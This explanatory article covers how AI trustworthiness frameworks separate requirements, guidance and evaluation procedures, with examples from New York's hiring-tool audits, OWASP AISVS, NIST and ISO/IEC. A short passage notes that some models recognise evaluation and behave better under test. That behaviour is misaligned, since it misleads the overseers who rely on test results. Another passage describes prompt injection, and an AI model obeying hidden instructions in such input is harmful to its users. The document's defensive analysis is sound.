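# Testing Criteria for AI Trustworthiness: Requirements, Guidance and Evaluation Procedures

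## What trustworthiness frameworks contain: requirements, guidance and evaluation procedures

Frameworks for trustworthy AI set out what an AI system, or the organisation behind it, should be like and how others could check. Standards bodies, legislatures, government agencies, industry groups and AI developers all write them. They vary in length and legal force, but most consist of the same three kinds of text. A requirement is a statement that anyone claiming to conform to the framework must meet. Guidance offers advice, explanations or examples. An evaluation procedure describes how to gather evidence about a system and reach a result. The three often appear on the same page in similar vocabulary, so developers can say they "follow" a framework whether they read some advice, ran a test or met a requirement.

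### What "trustworthiness" means

*Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders are the people with something at risk. For software that screens job applications, they include the applicants as well as the employer who bought it. "Verifiable" covers both measurement and demonstration by objective evidence, so a system that behaves well is not trustworthy in this sense unless someone can show that it does. The definition also applies to data, services and organisations.

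The vocabulary names fifteen properties as instances of trustworthiness: accountability, accuracy, authenticity, availability, controllability, integrity, privacy, quality, reliability, resilience, robustness, safety, security, transparency and usability. Some are much easier to turn into tests than others. Robustness is the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under "a variety of circumstances". The older AI standard from which ISO/IEC took that definition had "any" circumstances, which no tester could cover. Transparency, for a system, is a property "to imply openness and accountability", and it is hard to see what one would measure. The list doesn't include fairness, although many people would look for it first in a hiring tool. However, the list is open-ended, and ISO/IEC lets the context determine which properties matter.

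This vocabulary contains definitions, and ISO/IEC's drafting rules forbid requirements in definitions, so a system cannot pass or fail it. Criteria for checking a system have to come from other kinds of statements.

### Three sentences about a hiring tool

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023 and explains it in a set of questions and answers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques and that substantially assist or replace human discretion, including in the early screening of applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require that algorithmic bias audits be conducted and published for commercial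 products.

The *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York prohibits an employer from using or continuing to use an automated employment decision tool if more than a year has passed since the tool's last bias audit. An inspector can reach a yes-or-no answer on compliance by comparing the date of the last audit with the date the tool was used.

DCWP's answer on whether an employer may limit the past data used in an audit contains both a requirement and advice. The published summary "must" give the source and explanation of the data, so an employer that leaves out the source has broken a rule. The next sentence advises that if the data covers only one region or period, "the audit should explain why". An employer whose audit names the source but doesn't explain the choice of a single region has ignored that advice without breaking a rule.

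The same city rule that sets the obligation also describes the test. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The result is the impact ratio, and 1.00 means the group's rate equals the highest. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In the worked example in the Rules of the City of New York, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. Black applicants have a ratio of 0.84 relative to white applicants. The lowest ratio, 0.789, is for Native American or Alaska Native women, and it is based on only 17 applicants, 7 of whom were selected. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios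 if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but must justify the omission and still report the group's numbers.

In a second worked example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". The auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, then compares scoring rates between groups. The scoring rate is 25% for Asian women and 75% for Hispanic men, and the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33.

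According to DCWP, Local Law 144 requires the audit but no specific action on results such as the 0.33, although employers remain subject to federal, state and city laws against discrimination. The city wrote an evaluation procedure without an acceptance criterion, the value or condition that separates a pass from a fail. The employer with the "culture fit" tool can fully satisfy the audit obligation by having the audit done on time and publishing the 0.33.

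This makes the phrase "passed its bias audit" ambiguous. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass such audits while still discriminating by race and role. Under the New York law alone, "passed" could mean little more than that the audit took place. The audit is also narrower than its name suggests. *Null Compliance* points out that it measures only one type of bias, disparate impact (a difference in outcomes between groups), and only for race and gender. A tool that rejected every applicant over fifty could therefore still produce perfect ratios.

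### How standards mark the difference

City rules use ordinary legal English, but standards bodies follow a stricter code, much of which concerns the choice of verbs. ISO/IEC (2021) sets out this code in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the rules for drafting ISO and IEC documents. It defines a requirement as an expression "that conveys objectively verifiable criteria to be fulfilled", and anyone claiming conformance with the document must meet those criteria without deviation. A recommendation conveys a choice or course of action that the drafters consider particularly suitable, without necessarily mentioning or excluding others. In its negative form, a recommendation discourages a choice or course of action without prohibiting it.

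Each kind of statement has its own verb. The sentences about hiring tools in this table are invented.

| Verb | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| shall | Requirement | The provider shall record the date of each bias audit. |
| should | Recommendation | The provider should repeat the audit after retraining the model. |
| may | Permission | The auditor may use test data where past data is scarce. |
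| can | Possibility or capability | Very small groups can produce unstable ratios. |
| must | A constraint from outside the document, such as a law | Employers must also obey anti-discrimination law. |

In an ISO document, "must" (the last row) only states something that is true regardless of the document, although in everyday English it is at least as strong as "shall". The ISO/IEC examples are Japanese building law and the need of fish to balance the salt in their bodies. Commands count as requirements, just as "shall" statements do, so anyone carrying out a test method that says "Switch on the recorder" has to do so.

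The Directives also tell drafters not to write "may not" for a prohibition, since a reader could take it to mean "need not". New York's rule uses "may not" for its central prohibition and "must" for the contents of the audit, yet it still binds employers. The Directives' verb conventions apply only in documents whose drafters adopted them. Readers of a law, a company policy or an industry checklist first have to find out which convention, if any, its drafters followed.

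ISO/IEC states that its documents do not by themselves oblige anyone to follow them, so even a requirement worded with "shall" is not binding on its own. A law or contract can make it binding by referring to the document. Otherwise, a company may ignore the whole standard, but it cannot claim conformance if it skips a "shall" that applies to it.

The status of a sentence depends on its place in the document as well as its verb. ISO/IEC calls an element normative if it describes the document's scope or sets out its provisions, which include both requirements and recommendations. An informative element helps the reader understand or use the document, or gives background. Forewords, introductions and bibliographies are always informative. The clauses that give definitions and test methods are normative. An annex can be either, and its heading must include the label "(normative)" or "(informative)".

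"Normative" does not mean "binding". A "should" in a normative clause leaves the developer free to do otherwise. A "shall" in an informative annex may belong to an optional test method, in which case it applies only to people who choose that method, and a developer can claim conformance without using it. Test methods are normative, but ISO/IEC forbids drafters to imply in them that anybody has to perform the test. The method specifies how to test, and the duty to test has to come from somewhere else, such as another clause, a contract or a regulation. The New York rule has the same two parts, with the duty in its opening subdivision and the calculations in those that follow.

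### Why the title does not settle it

A single document can contain requirements, guidance and evaluation procedures, so its title does not reliably show which of these a given sentence is. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a standard may provide "rules, guidelines or characteristics", so it can consist entirely of advice, as ISO 26000, *Guidance on social responsibility*, does. Ordinary committee documents cannot use the word "Guide" in their titles, because ISO and IEC reserve it for documents about standardisation itself. A Technical Specification may contain requirements, but a Technical Report cannot contain requirements or even recommendations. "Framework" is not an ISO/IEC document type, so anyone can use the word in a title.

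AI documents are just as hard to classify. The OWASP AI Security Verification Standard, from a non-profit software security community, lists security requirements. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. A supplier's brochure may list all three together, as if they supported the same kind of claim. It is safer to check each sentence's verb, the status of the clause around it, and whether a law or contract makes it compulsory.

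### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is the general name for checking against requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and notes that the outcome can be negative. It defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". Trustworthiness concerns what stakeholders expect, while conformity assessment covers only the expectations that somebody wrote down. For example, applicants in New York presumably expect a hiring tool to treat them fairly, but the requirement stated in the city's rule is that an auditor calculate certain ratios.

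ISO/IEC treats testing and auditing as separate forms of conformity assessment. Testing determines one or more characteristics of a thing by following a procedure. In an audit, auditors gather information and judge how far the thing fulfils requirements set before the audit. By these definitions, New York's "bias audit" looks more like a test, since the auditor determines the ratios but has no required value to judge them against.

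The vocabulary also sorts checks by who carries them out:

- A first-party check is one by the organisation that provides the system, or that is itself under assessment. The vendor of a hiring tool that examines its own product is doing this.
- A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the system, such as an employer about to buy the tool. ISO/IEC also places here the regulators who apply product laws to protect consumers and the public.
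- A third-party check comes from a person or body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

ISO/IEC counts a check as first-party even when an outside consultant does it, if the consultant acts on the vendor's behalf and under the vendor's control. Similarly, New York's DCWP does not consider auditors independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, took part in using, developing or distributing the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. But the department keeps no list of approved auditors, and a vendor may arrange the audit of its own tool. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes in its training slides that although third parties have no interest in the deal between buyer and seller, they do have a financial interest in the assessment.

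Checks by a public authority can also fall short. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit by the New York State Comptroller, who in December 2025 called the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" and cited inaccurate compliance reviews, among other problems. The obligation to hold a recent audit is among the easiest requirements to verify, but verifying it still depends on competent reviewers.

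For a tester and a developer, the practical differences between the kinds of text come down to this:

| Kind of text | Who is addressed | What a tester can return | What a developer can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Anyone who claims conformity, or whom a law or contract binds | A verdict: pass, fail, inconclusive or not applicable | "Our system meets this requirement of this edition." |
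| Guidance | Anyone who wants help with a design or a decision | No verdict; at most a note on which advice the developer took up | "We used this guidance when we built the system." |
| Evaluation procedure | The person who carries out the check | A result, and a verdict only if there is an acceptance criterion | "This body tested this version by this procedure, with this result." |

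## How a requirement is written so that a tester can reach a verdict

New York's rule on recent bias audits is easy to check because it has five parts: an actor (the employer), an object (the hiring tool), a condition (the employer uses the tool), an acceptance criterion (no more than one year since the last audit), and evidence (the audit date and the dates of use). A company that stopped using the tool last spring doesn't need a new audit because it no longer meets the condition.

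Many requirements for AI systems lack at least one of these parts. The tester then has to either supply what is missing from personal judgement, which another tester may not share, or reach no verdict.

### What a tester loses when a part is missing

If a requirement does not name who must act, a tester can find a fault but cannot tell who is responsible for it. This problem arises easily with AI because companies often build products on models that other companies host. *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, a chapter in the working draft of the OWASP AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), has a separate group of requirements for hosted models, which "may change behavior without notice". Suppose a bank's chatbot gives worse answers after the provider updates the model, and a requirement reads "Model changes shall undergo testing before release". The bank and the provider could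 each read this as making the other responsible for the test.

If a requirement does not say clearly what to test, the developer can choose what to show. A tester who asks for "the AI system" may receive a copy of the model without the filters, stored documents and connected tools in the version customers use. HITRUST, which runs a security certification programme, lists the parts of the AI system that a requirement applies to. One requirement on access privileges, for example, applies to the deployed model and its safety and security systems.

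Adding a condition to a requirement lets a tester give a verdict of "not applicable". *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* is the draft AISVS chapter on agents, AI systems that plan and carry out actions by using other software. It requires developers to define and test ways of reversing an agent's actions "where rollback is feasible". An email can't be recalled once a stranger has read it, so the tester can exclude that action. Without the condition, every agent that sends email would fail. The wording is still weak because the developer will usually decide what is feasible.

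A missing acceptance criterion does the most damage. *V2. Model Lifecycle*, part of an earlier security standard for systems built on language models, requires developers to acquire training data from "trustworthy sources". A tester can list the sources but has no criterion for judging them. One tester might accept any well-known data repository while another accepts only suppliers under contract, and both readings would be consistent with the text.

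If a requirement doesn't specify what evidence to examine, two testers may reach different verdicts. For a single requirement, HITRUST's assessors check whether the company has a policy and, separately, how often it applied its process to the issues it found. A company with an excellent policy that nobody follows would do well on the first check and badly on the second. A tester in a hurry can stop at the policy if the requirement allows either kind of evidence. The AISVS draft improves on "trustworthy sources" by adding integrity checks and a documented chain of custody. It still refers to trusted sources of training data, but the tester at least knows which records to request.

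### ISO/IEC 17007, a standard for people who write requirements

ISO/IEC 17007 offers guidance on these problems to people drafting documents "suitable for use for conformity assessment". It is for regulators, purchasers and industry associations as well as standards committees.

In the first edition (2009), ISO/IEC advised drafters to write requirements as results or outcomes, together with "limiting values and tolerances, where pertinent", and the methods for determining them. In the terms used above, the limiting values and tolerances are the acceptance criterion, and the methods produce the evidence. The aim was for a manufacturer, a customer and an independent laboratory to get comparable results when they assess the same product.

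The 2009 edition also favored performance requirements over design requirements, to leave room for new technology. The performance requirement "A stolen credential shall stop working within an hour" lets engineers choose the method, whereas the design requirement "Credentials shall rotate" prescribes one technique without specifying the result.

The second edition replaced the first in February 2026. ISO/IEC now distinguishes three categories of provision:

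- Specified requirements apply to the object itself. New York's one-year limit is an example.
- Methods and procedures apply to a single activity, such as the calculation of impact ratios.
- Rules and methodology govern the assessment as a whole, including who may carry it out and what kind of certificate follows.

In the 2024 draft of the revision, ISO/IEC explained why drafters should keep requirements separate from assessment methodology. Requirements bind the provider of a product, while the methodology binds the people who assess it, and a contract or regulation can impose each on the right party only if it can cite them separately. Separation also lets users who want a product to meet the same requirements choose different kinds of assessment. One buyer of a hiring tool may accept the vendor's own declaration, while another may insist on an independent certificate. When testers need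 test methods to get repeatable results, the draft allowed those methods in the same document as the requirements, but in a separate section.

The draft also distinguished a method from a methodology. Demonstrating that a product fulfils its requirements takes more than a single test method, because somebody also has to select what to test, review whether the evidence is adequate, and decide whether the product conforms. A laboratory's statement that its samples met the requirements is therefore narrower than a statement of conformity for the product.

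### AISVS 1.0

The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, from the software security community OWASP, covers many of the same topics as the ISO committees' work. It reached version 1.0 in 2026, with 191 requirements in 12 chapters that cover training data, input validation, access control, the supply chain, model behaviour, agents and monitoring, among other topics. One chapter is about the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools. OWASP modelled the AISVS on its older standard for web applications. The AISVS leaves governance and risk management to documents such as the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and it recommends no products.

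Each requirement belongs to one of three levels:

| Level | Kind of control | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential baseline | All AI applications, including internal and low-risk tools |
| 2 | Standard | Production systems, customer-facing AI, systems that process personal data |
| 3 | Advanced, against sophisticated attacks | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, high-value targets, regulated industries |

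Organisations choose their own target level. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems but does not require it. A bank could assess its customer chatbot at Level 1 and truthfully report that it met Level 1, so a claim to "meet AISVS" means little without the level.

Under the drafting rules in the working draft's preface, every requirement begins with "Verify that" and must allow someone to validate conformance objectively, through testing, inspection or audit. The rules exclude "subjective or aspirational guidance", so the catalogue would not include a sentence such as "Developers should foster a culture of security".

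"Verify that" is an instruction to the tester. The clause that follows states the developer's duty, but often has no human subject (for example, credentials rotate, quotas apply or logs resist tampering). The part-Japanese edition of the draft has a column that assigns each requirement to the developer, the verifier or both. The April 2026 copy of the chapter on agents lacks this column, so its readers have to work out who is responsible for each requirement.

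OWASP gives each requirement an identifier, such as v1.0-C9.4.3, which lists the version, chapter, section and requirement. The version matters because a requirement's number can change. In the April draft, 9.4.3 was the requirement for tamper-evident audit logs and 9.4.4 was credential rotation, but in version 1.0 credential rotation is C9.4.3. A test report that records only "C9.4.3: pass" could refer to either requirement. OWASP therefore asks writers to include the version, treats an identifier without one as referring to the latest text, and locks each release's folder so that nobody can alter the wording behind an old report. ISO/IEC 17007 had the same convention in 2009 for references between documents.

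Most of the missing evidence is in a companion to the standard, the research wiki. It covers all 191 requirements in 60 pages. For each one it lists the attacks and real incidents that the control addresses, a "verification approach" with audit steps, tools and evidence to collect, and notes on gaps such as immature tools or open research questions. OWASP describes this as context beyond the requirement text. A tester who collects different evidence has therefore not departed from the standard, and two testers may still work differently. (OWASP describes AI tests at greater length in its separate AI Testing Guide.)

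### One requirement in detail: v1.0-C9.4.3

The full text of the requirement is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A credential is a key, certificate or token that an agent uses to prove its identity to other software. To rotate a credential, the operator issues a new one and disables the old one, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential.

The object is clear enough. The requirement has no condition, so it covers every agent that has such credentials. It doesn't specify an actor, although in practice this will be whoever operates the agent. The acceptance criterion requires both that a schedule exists and that the credentials rotate according to it.

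A tester can start by asking the operator for its credential rotation schedule. If there is none, the verdict is fail. If the schedule calls for rotation every 90 days, the tester draws a sample of credentials and looks up when the operator issued and disabled each one. If a credential issued 200 days ago is still live, the verdict is fail. If the logs go back only two weeks, the tester cannot tell whether the operator follows the 90-day schedule, and the verdict is inconclusive. The test requires no specialist knowledge of AI, and two competent testers with the same logs should reach the same verdict.

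Testers cannot decide whether rotating credentials every 90 days is often enough, because the requirement sets no maximum interval. An operator that rotates credentials every day and one that rotates them every five years both pass if they keep to their schedules. Yet the requirement is meant to limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. If the theft happens at a random moment and nobody notices, the thief can use the credential for half the rotation interval on average, which is 12 hours with the first operator and two and a half years with the second.

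The April draft of the same requirement was longer. Besides scheduled rotation, it required rotation when there were signs of compromise, "rapid revocation" of suspect credentials, and quarantine. A tester would have had trouble applying it because it set no time limit for "rapid" and combined several duties. If an operator rotated on schedule but failed to quarantine a suspect agent, a single verdict of fail would not show which duty the operator had neglected. The sentence in version 1.0 contains only one duty, which makes the verdict clearer.

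### Four requirements from other parts of the draft

OWASP reorganised the standard between the 14-chapter draft and the release. The next examples use the draft's wording and numbering, so they show how the drafters wrote requirements but should not be cited as the text of version 1.0.

Requirement 3.4.2, on changes to models, covers the materials that go into training, such as scripts, configuration files and prompt templates. Developers must keep them under version control and get a colleague's approval before using them in training. The text itself states the criterion, so a tester can pick a training run, find the files that went into it, and look for an approval dated before the run. The tester can't tell from the record whether the colleague read the files before approving them.

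Requirement 2.1.1 concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads. Developers must screen all external inputs with a set of detection rules or a classifier. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the draft, asks what detection rate the screen should achieve and how many false alarms are acceptable. The requirement specifies neither, so a developer could claim to meet it with a classifier that catches one attack in a hundred. The criterion needs both figures, because a screen that blocked every input would catch every attack but make the product useless. It also needs to specify a set of attacks on which to measure them.

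Requirement 7.2.2, in the chapter *Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance*, deals with fabricated answers. When the confidence score of an answer falls below a "defined threshold", the application must block the answer or show a fallback message. A tester can check this by entering questions that produce low scores, and an application that displays a low-scoring answer fails. But the developer chooses both the threshold and the scoring method. If an invented court case scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the application can show it to the user and still pass, because the test only checks whether the application withholds low-scoring answers.

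Requirement 7.8.2, in the same chapter, comes closer to what users care about. It applies to systems that look up documents before they answer. Each sourced claim in an answer must be traceable to a specific retrieved passage, and the system must flag unsupported claims before the user sees the answer. Because this covers each claim, one unsupported, unflagged claim is enough for a fail. A pass is harder to establish, since the tester can only sample the answers and has to judge whether each passage supports its claim. If a passage reads "most patients recovered within a week" and the answer reads "patients recover within a week", reasonable testers may disagree.

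### Sorting requirements by what they cover and who sets the criterion

These requirements fall into four groups, according to whether the developer has to show that a document exists, that people follow a process, that a control works, or that the system reaches an outcome. They also differ in who, if anyone, sets the acceptance criterion. A requirement may state the criterion, leave it to the developer (usually with the word "defined"), or have none.

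One control in *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, sets a minimum frequency by calling for independent assessments "at least annually". Separate steps for the auditor follow, one of which is to obtain existing assurance reports and check whether their scope included risks specific to AI. Without that step, a company could meet the minimum with yearly assessments that never covered its AI.

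The table applies both questions to requirements from AISVS and the Cloud Security Alliance. All the requirement numbers except v1.0-C9.4.3 are from the AISVS draft.

| Requirement | What the developer must show | Who sets the criterion | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5.1: inventory of hosted models | A document exists | Drafters | Whether anyone uses the inventory |
| 3.4.2: approval before training | A process is followed | Drafters | Whether the reviewer looked closely |
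| Cloud Security Alliance: yearly independent assessment | A process is followed | Drafters | How thorough the assessment was |
| v1.0-C9.4.3: credential rotation | A process is followed | Developer | Whether the interval is short enough |
| 9.2.4: single-use approvals for risky actions | A control works | Drafters | Whether the approver understood the action |
| 9.8.6: shutdown of a group of agents within a pre-defined time | A control works | Developer | Whether the agents can do harm within that time |
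| 7.2.2: blocking of low-confidence answers | A control works | Developer | Whether wrong answers get low scores |
| 2.1.1: screening for prompt injection | A control works | Nobody | What share of attacks it catches |
| 9.8.2: detection of unsafe behaviour among agents | A control works | Nobody | Which behaviour counts as unsafe |
| 7.8.2: sourced claims traceable to passages | An outcome is reached | Drafters, with room for judgement | Whether the source was right |

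Requirement 9.2.4 is an excellent security requirement because its test gives a clear pass or fail. When a human approves a risky action by an agent, the approval must work only once. The tester submits the same approval twice, and the second attempt must fail. Requirement 9.8.2 is much harder to test. It covers "unsafe emergent behavior" among groups of agents, such as deadlocks and "abnormal call graphs". A tester can stage a deadlock, in which two agents wait for each other indefinitely, but can't recognise an abnormal pattern of calls without a description of a normal one, which nobody has provided.

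Some requirements leave room for dispute. Requirement 9.5.1 calls for encryption with "current recommended protocols" and mentions TLS 1.3 or later only as an example. Most testers would treat TLS 1.3 as the criterion, but the criterion actually depends on whose recommendations are current, so a developer using an unusual protocol could argue that it meets the requirement.

### Why the easiest requirements to check matter least

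A tester can verify an approval date or an encryption setting in minutes by checking records or configuration, and another tester will get the same answer. Model behaviour is harder to test because it varies with the input. To decide whether a chatbot invents facts, a tester needs a sample of questions, a way to recognise an invented fact, and a tolerable rate of invented facts. For many AI behaviours, there is no generally accepted rate.

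Yet stakeholders' expectations, on which the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness rests, mostly concern behaviour. A bank customer, for example, expects that a stranger cannot use the bank's agent to empty an account. The draft chapter on agents opens with a similar aim, that agents must execute "only authorized, intended, and bounded actions". A tester who infers from credential rotation that an agent meets this aim must also assume that the rotation interval is short, that a thief has no other way in, and that the agent's permissions are narrow. Other requirements in the chapter address some of these assumptions, but the verdict on C9.4.3 covers only whether credentials are rotated.

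OWASP's levels reflect how much protection a system needs, not how easy the requirements are to check. In the April draft, credential rotation was a Level 3 requirement although it is simple to check, while screening for prompt injection was a Level 1 requirement that set no detection rate. So even at Level 1, a developer faces requirements on which a pass may mean very little.

Some models can recognise that they are being evaluated and behave better than they would in normal use. This affects tests in which the model's own answers are the evidence, and these are the tests that bear most directly on trustworthiness. It does not affect checks of a credential's date of issue, an approval record, or the rejection of a second-hand approval by ordinary software. The blog post *The First Real Standard for AI Security* therefore goes too far when it says that a model that behaves well only under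 test "renders every control unverified in practice". On that basis, it calls the draft's decision to deal with the problem only at Level 3 "precisely backwards".

Writing more numbers into requirements would make them easier to test, but one number may not suit every system. A requirement for credential rotation could read, "The operator shall disable each agent credential no later than 30 days after issue, as shown by the issuing system's logs for the past year." This has an actor, an object, a criterion and evidence, and the five-year schedule would fail. However, 30 days may be far too long for an agent that moves money and needlessly strict for one that books meeting rooms. Any figure for prompt injection would also depend on the attacks in the test set, and attackers would soon use others. The blog post calls for a framework for establishing what is good enough for each control, rather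 than prescriptive thresholds. If developers applied such a framework themselves, they would still choose the number, but they would have to give reasons that a tester could examine.

### The charge of box-ticking

Critics argue that checklists reward paperwork over improvements to the model. A developer with a limited budget and 191 requirements will start with those that cost the least to pass. Writing an inventory takes an afternoon, while lowering the rate of invented answers may take months. If a customer counts passes, a company with complete paperwork looks better than one that spent its time on the model. Letting developers set their own criteria makes this worse, because a company can pass by choosing an easy threshold.

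People who favour AISVS recognise the danger. Writing for the assurance firm LRQA, Beard says in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that governance documents alone do not prove that controls work, and warns security chiefs not to treat the standard as an annual checklist. He wants them to use it in design reviews and penetration tests, where testers attack the system as an intruder would. In the talk *OWASP AISVS*, Komenda (2026), one of the project's leaders, starts from the idea that security should be "verifiable and measurable". Under the rotation requirement, a tester can verify the schedule without measuring how much safer it makes the agent.

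Some practitioners use the AISVS requirements before there is anything to test. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) argues that the value of AISVS lies in the conversation it starts between architects, developers, business owners and security teams. They can discuss, for example, whether an agent can use a privileged tool without sufficient authorisation, and how the system keeps one user's data out of another user's session. If these questions wait until after deployment, the answers may require expensive changes to the architecture, whereas at the design stage a team can still change a diagram. Blueinfy's consultants report that teams who received the questions early found gaps themselves and needed fewer redesigns.

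That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Blueinfy is a security firm describing its own engagements, and it gives no figures or comparison with teams that didn't use the questionnaire. The reply also concerns a different use of the list. A team may learn a lot from arguing about how often to rotate credentials, but a customer who sees only the word "pass" can't tell what the team discussed.

Testers can fix part of this problem without waiting for a new edition. Where the developer sets the criterion, the tester can report the value next to the verdict, for example "v1.0-C9.4.3: pass, credentials rotate every 90 days". The tester has to find out the interval anyway, and a buyer who thinks 90 days is too long can then object. Where nobody set a criterion, as with the screen for prompt injection, the tester can report the measured detection and false-alarm rates and the attacks in the test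 set, and let the buyer decide whether the rates are good enough.

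## What guidance documents explain and why a system cannot fail them

When a requirement sets no acceptance criterion, developers and testers have to find one elsewhere, and they often look in guidance. Guidance imposes no duties, so a system cannot fail it, but it influences what developers build and what testers measure. It can sometimes also affect who wins a lawsuit.

### Making a vague phrase usable

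A lot of guidance exists to explain vague requirements that somebody else wrote. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models commits its signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture", a phrase that two testers could easily apply in opposite ways. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this part of the code as a lawyer would, from the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose, and also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. Most of the analysis concerns a neighbouring measure, which requires a company to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The paper provides a detailed checklist for that measure.

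A company that skips a checklist item has departed from one reading of the code. Whether it has broken its commitment depends on the code's wording, and the company can argue for a different reading.

Other guidance offers options. The AISVS research wiki suggests tools and audit steps, and ETSI's TR 104 128 gives examples of how to meet a European security standard. Regulators also adapt general advice to their own sector. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, wrote a framework for examiners who review how banks use advanced AI in lending, payments and fraud detection. The framework's 16 components include human control, vendor risk and testing, and the OCC labels its sample controls and risk tiers "illustrative".

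### The NIST framework and its Playbook

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is probably the best-known guidance on trustworthy AI. NIST developed it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations, released version 1.0 in January 2023, and offers it for voluntary use in any sector.

The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the context and risks of a particular system, Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding how to treat them. Under these functions NIST lists 72 outcomes, which are short descriptions of conditions in an organisation that manages its AI well. For each outcome, the companion Playbook gives an explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in the documentation, and further reading. NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

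One of the outcomes, Measure 2.5, begins, "The AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be valid and reliable." This sentence could appear in a standard if "is" were changed to "shall be", and a hurried buyer might mistake it for a requirement even as written.

However, the framework is voluntary, so a bank that does not use it has done nothing wrong. Measure 2.5 also lacks an acceptance criterion. Suppose a bank tests its customer chatbot on 500 questions and it answers 460 (92%) correctly. The measure gives no basis for deciding whether 92% demonstrates validity or whether 500 questions are enough. Measure 2.6, on safety, describes a system whose remaining risk does not exceed "the risk tolerance", but each organisation sets its own tolerance, and NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

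NIST also doesn't define conformity. An organisation may work on ten of the 72 outcomes or all of them, and the framework has no equivalent of the AISVS levels to show the organisation's progress.

The Playbook makes Measure 2.5 more useful, but it still isn't a test. Among other things, it suggests that developers consider three forms of validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, internal validity if nothing else could explain the result, and external validity if the result holds outside the test conditions. If the bank's own staff wrote the 500 questions, external validity is probably the weak point. Customers misspell product names that staff know, ask two things at once and don't say which account they mean. A developer who reads this advice may well go back and collect questions from real customers.

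The web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carries a notice that NIST is revising the framework. It also lists an instruction from the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan for the agency to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change.

NIST has been adding profiles, which adapt the framework to a technology or a sector. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 covers 12 risks and suggests about 200 actions. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile that will point operators to specific risk management practices.

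The new version won't change any system's verdict, since no system could pass or fail the old one. But it may change which risks developers look for when they use the framework. A developer that says it used "the NIST framework" should therefore give the version, just as a tester should when citing an AISVS identifier.

### ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 23894, *Guidance on risk management* (2023), covers similar topics for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It adds advice about AI to ISO 31000, the general risk management standard. ISO says organisations cannot use ISO 31000 for certification. One annex of ISO/IEC 23894 lists sources of risk, such as a lack of transparency, the level of automation and problems with machine learning. Another relates risk management to the stages of an AI system's life.

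It is easier to recognise as guidance than the NIST framework because it follows the ISO/IEC Directives. Its title includes the word "guidance" and its advice uses "should". NIST's outcomes are written in the present tense ("is demonstrated", "are documented"), so a reader who knows the ISO convention can't tell from the verbs whether they are guidance or requirements.

ISO/IEC 23894 also shows how guidance can work alongside a requirement. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI in an organisation, requires a process for assessing AI risks and refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for advice on risk management. An auditor who finds no risk assessment can report that the organisation does not conform to ISO/IEC 42001. If the organisation assessed its risks without consulting the list of risk sources in ISO/IEC 23894, the auditor cannot report that as a failure. The auditor can still ask how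 the organisation identified its risks and use the list to spot omissions, such as the level of automation. A serious omission may mean that the assessment does not meet ISO/IEC 42001, and the auditor would then cite the relevant clause of that standard.

### What a tester can do with guidance

Guidance can help a tester choose a method. In the bank's case, the Playbook's advice on external validity is a good reason to test on a new sample of real customer chats instead of reusing the staff's 500 questions.

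Guidance also helps a tester judge a justification. Suppose the bank says it tested only in English because most of its customers write in English. If a fifth of them write in Spanish, the reason is poor, and the tester can cite the second sentence of Measure 2.5, which describes an organisation that documents how far its results generalise. The tester can then report the gap, which is more useful to a buyer than many verdicts: "The bank measured accuracy on 500 English questions. It has no results for Spanish and did not document this limitation."

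The tester still can't write "Measure 2.5: fail", even if the developer did nothing at all, because a fail means that somebody did not do something they were required to do, and here the developer wasn't required to do anything. If the bank had advertised that its chatbot was "aligned with" the framework, the tester's findings might show that the advertisement was misleading, but that still wouldn't mean the chatbot had failed the framework.

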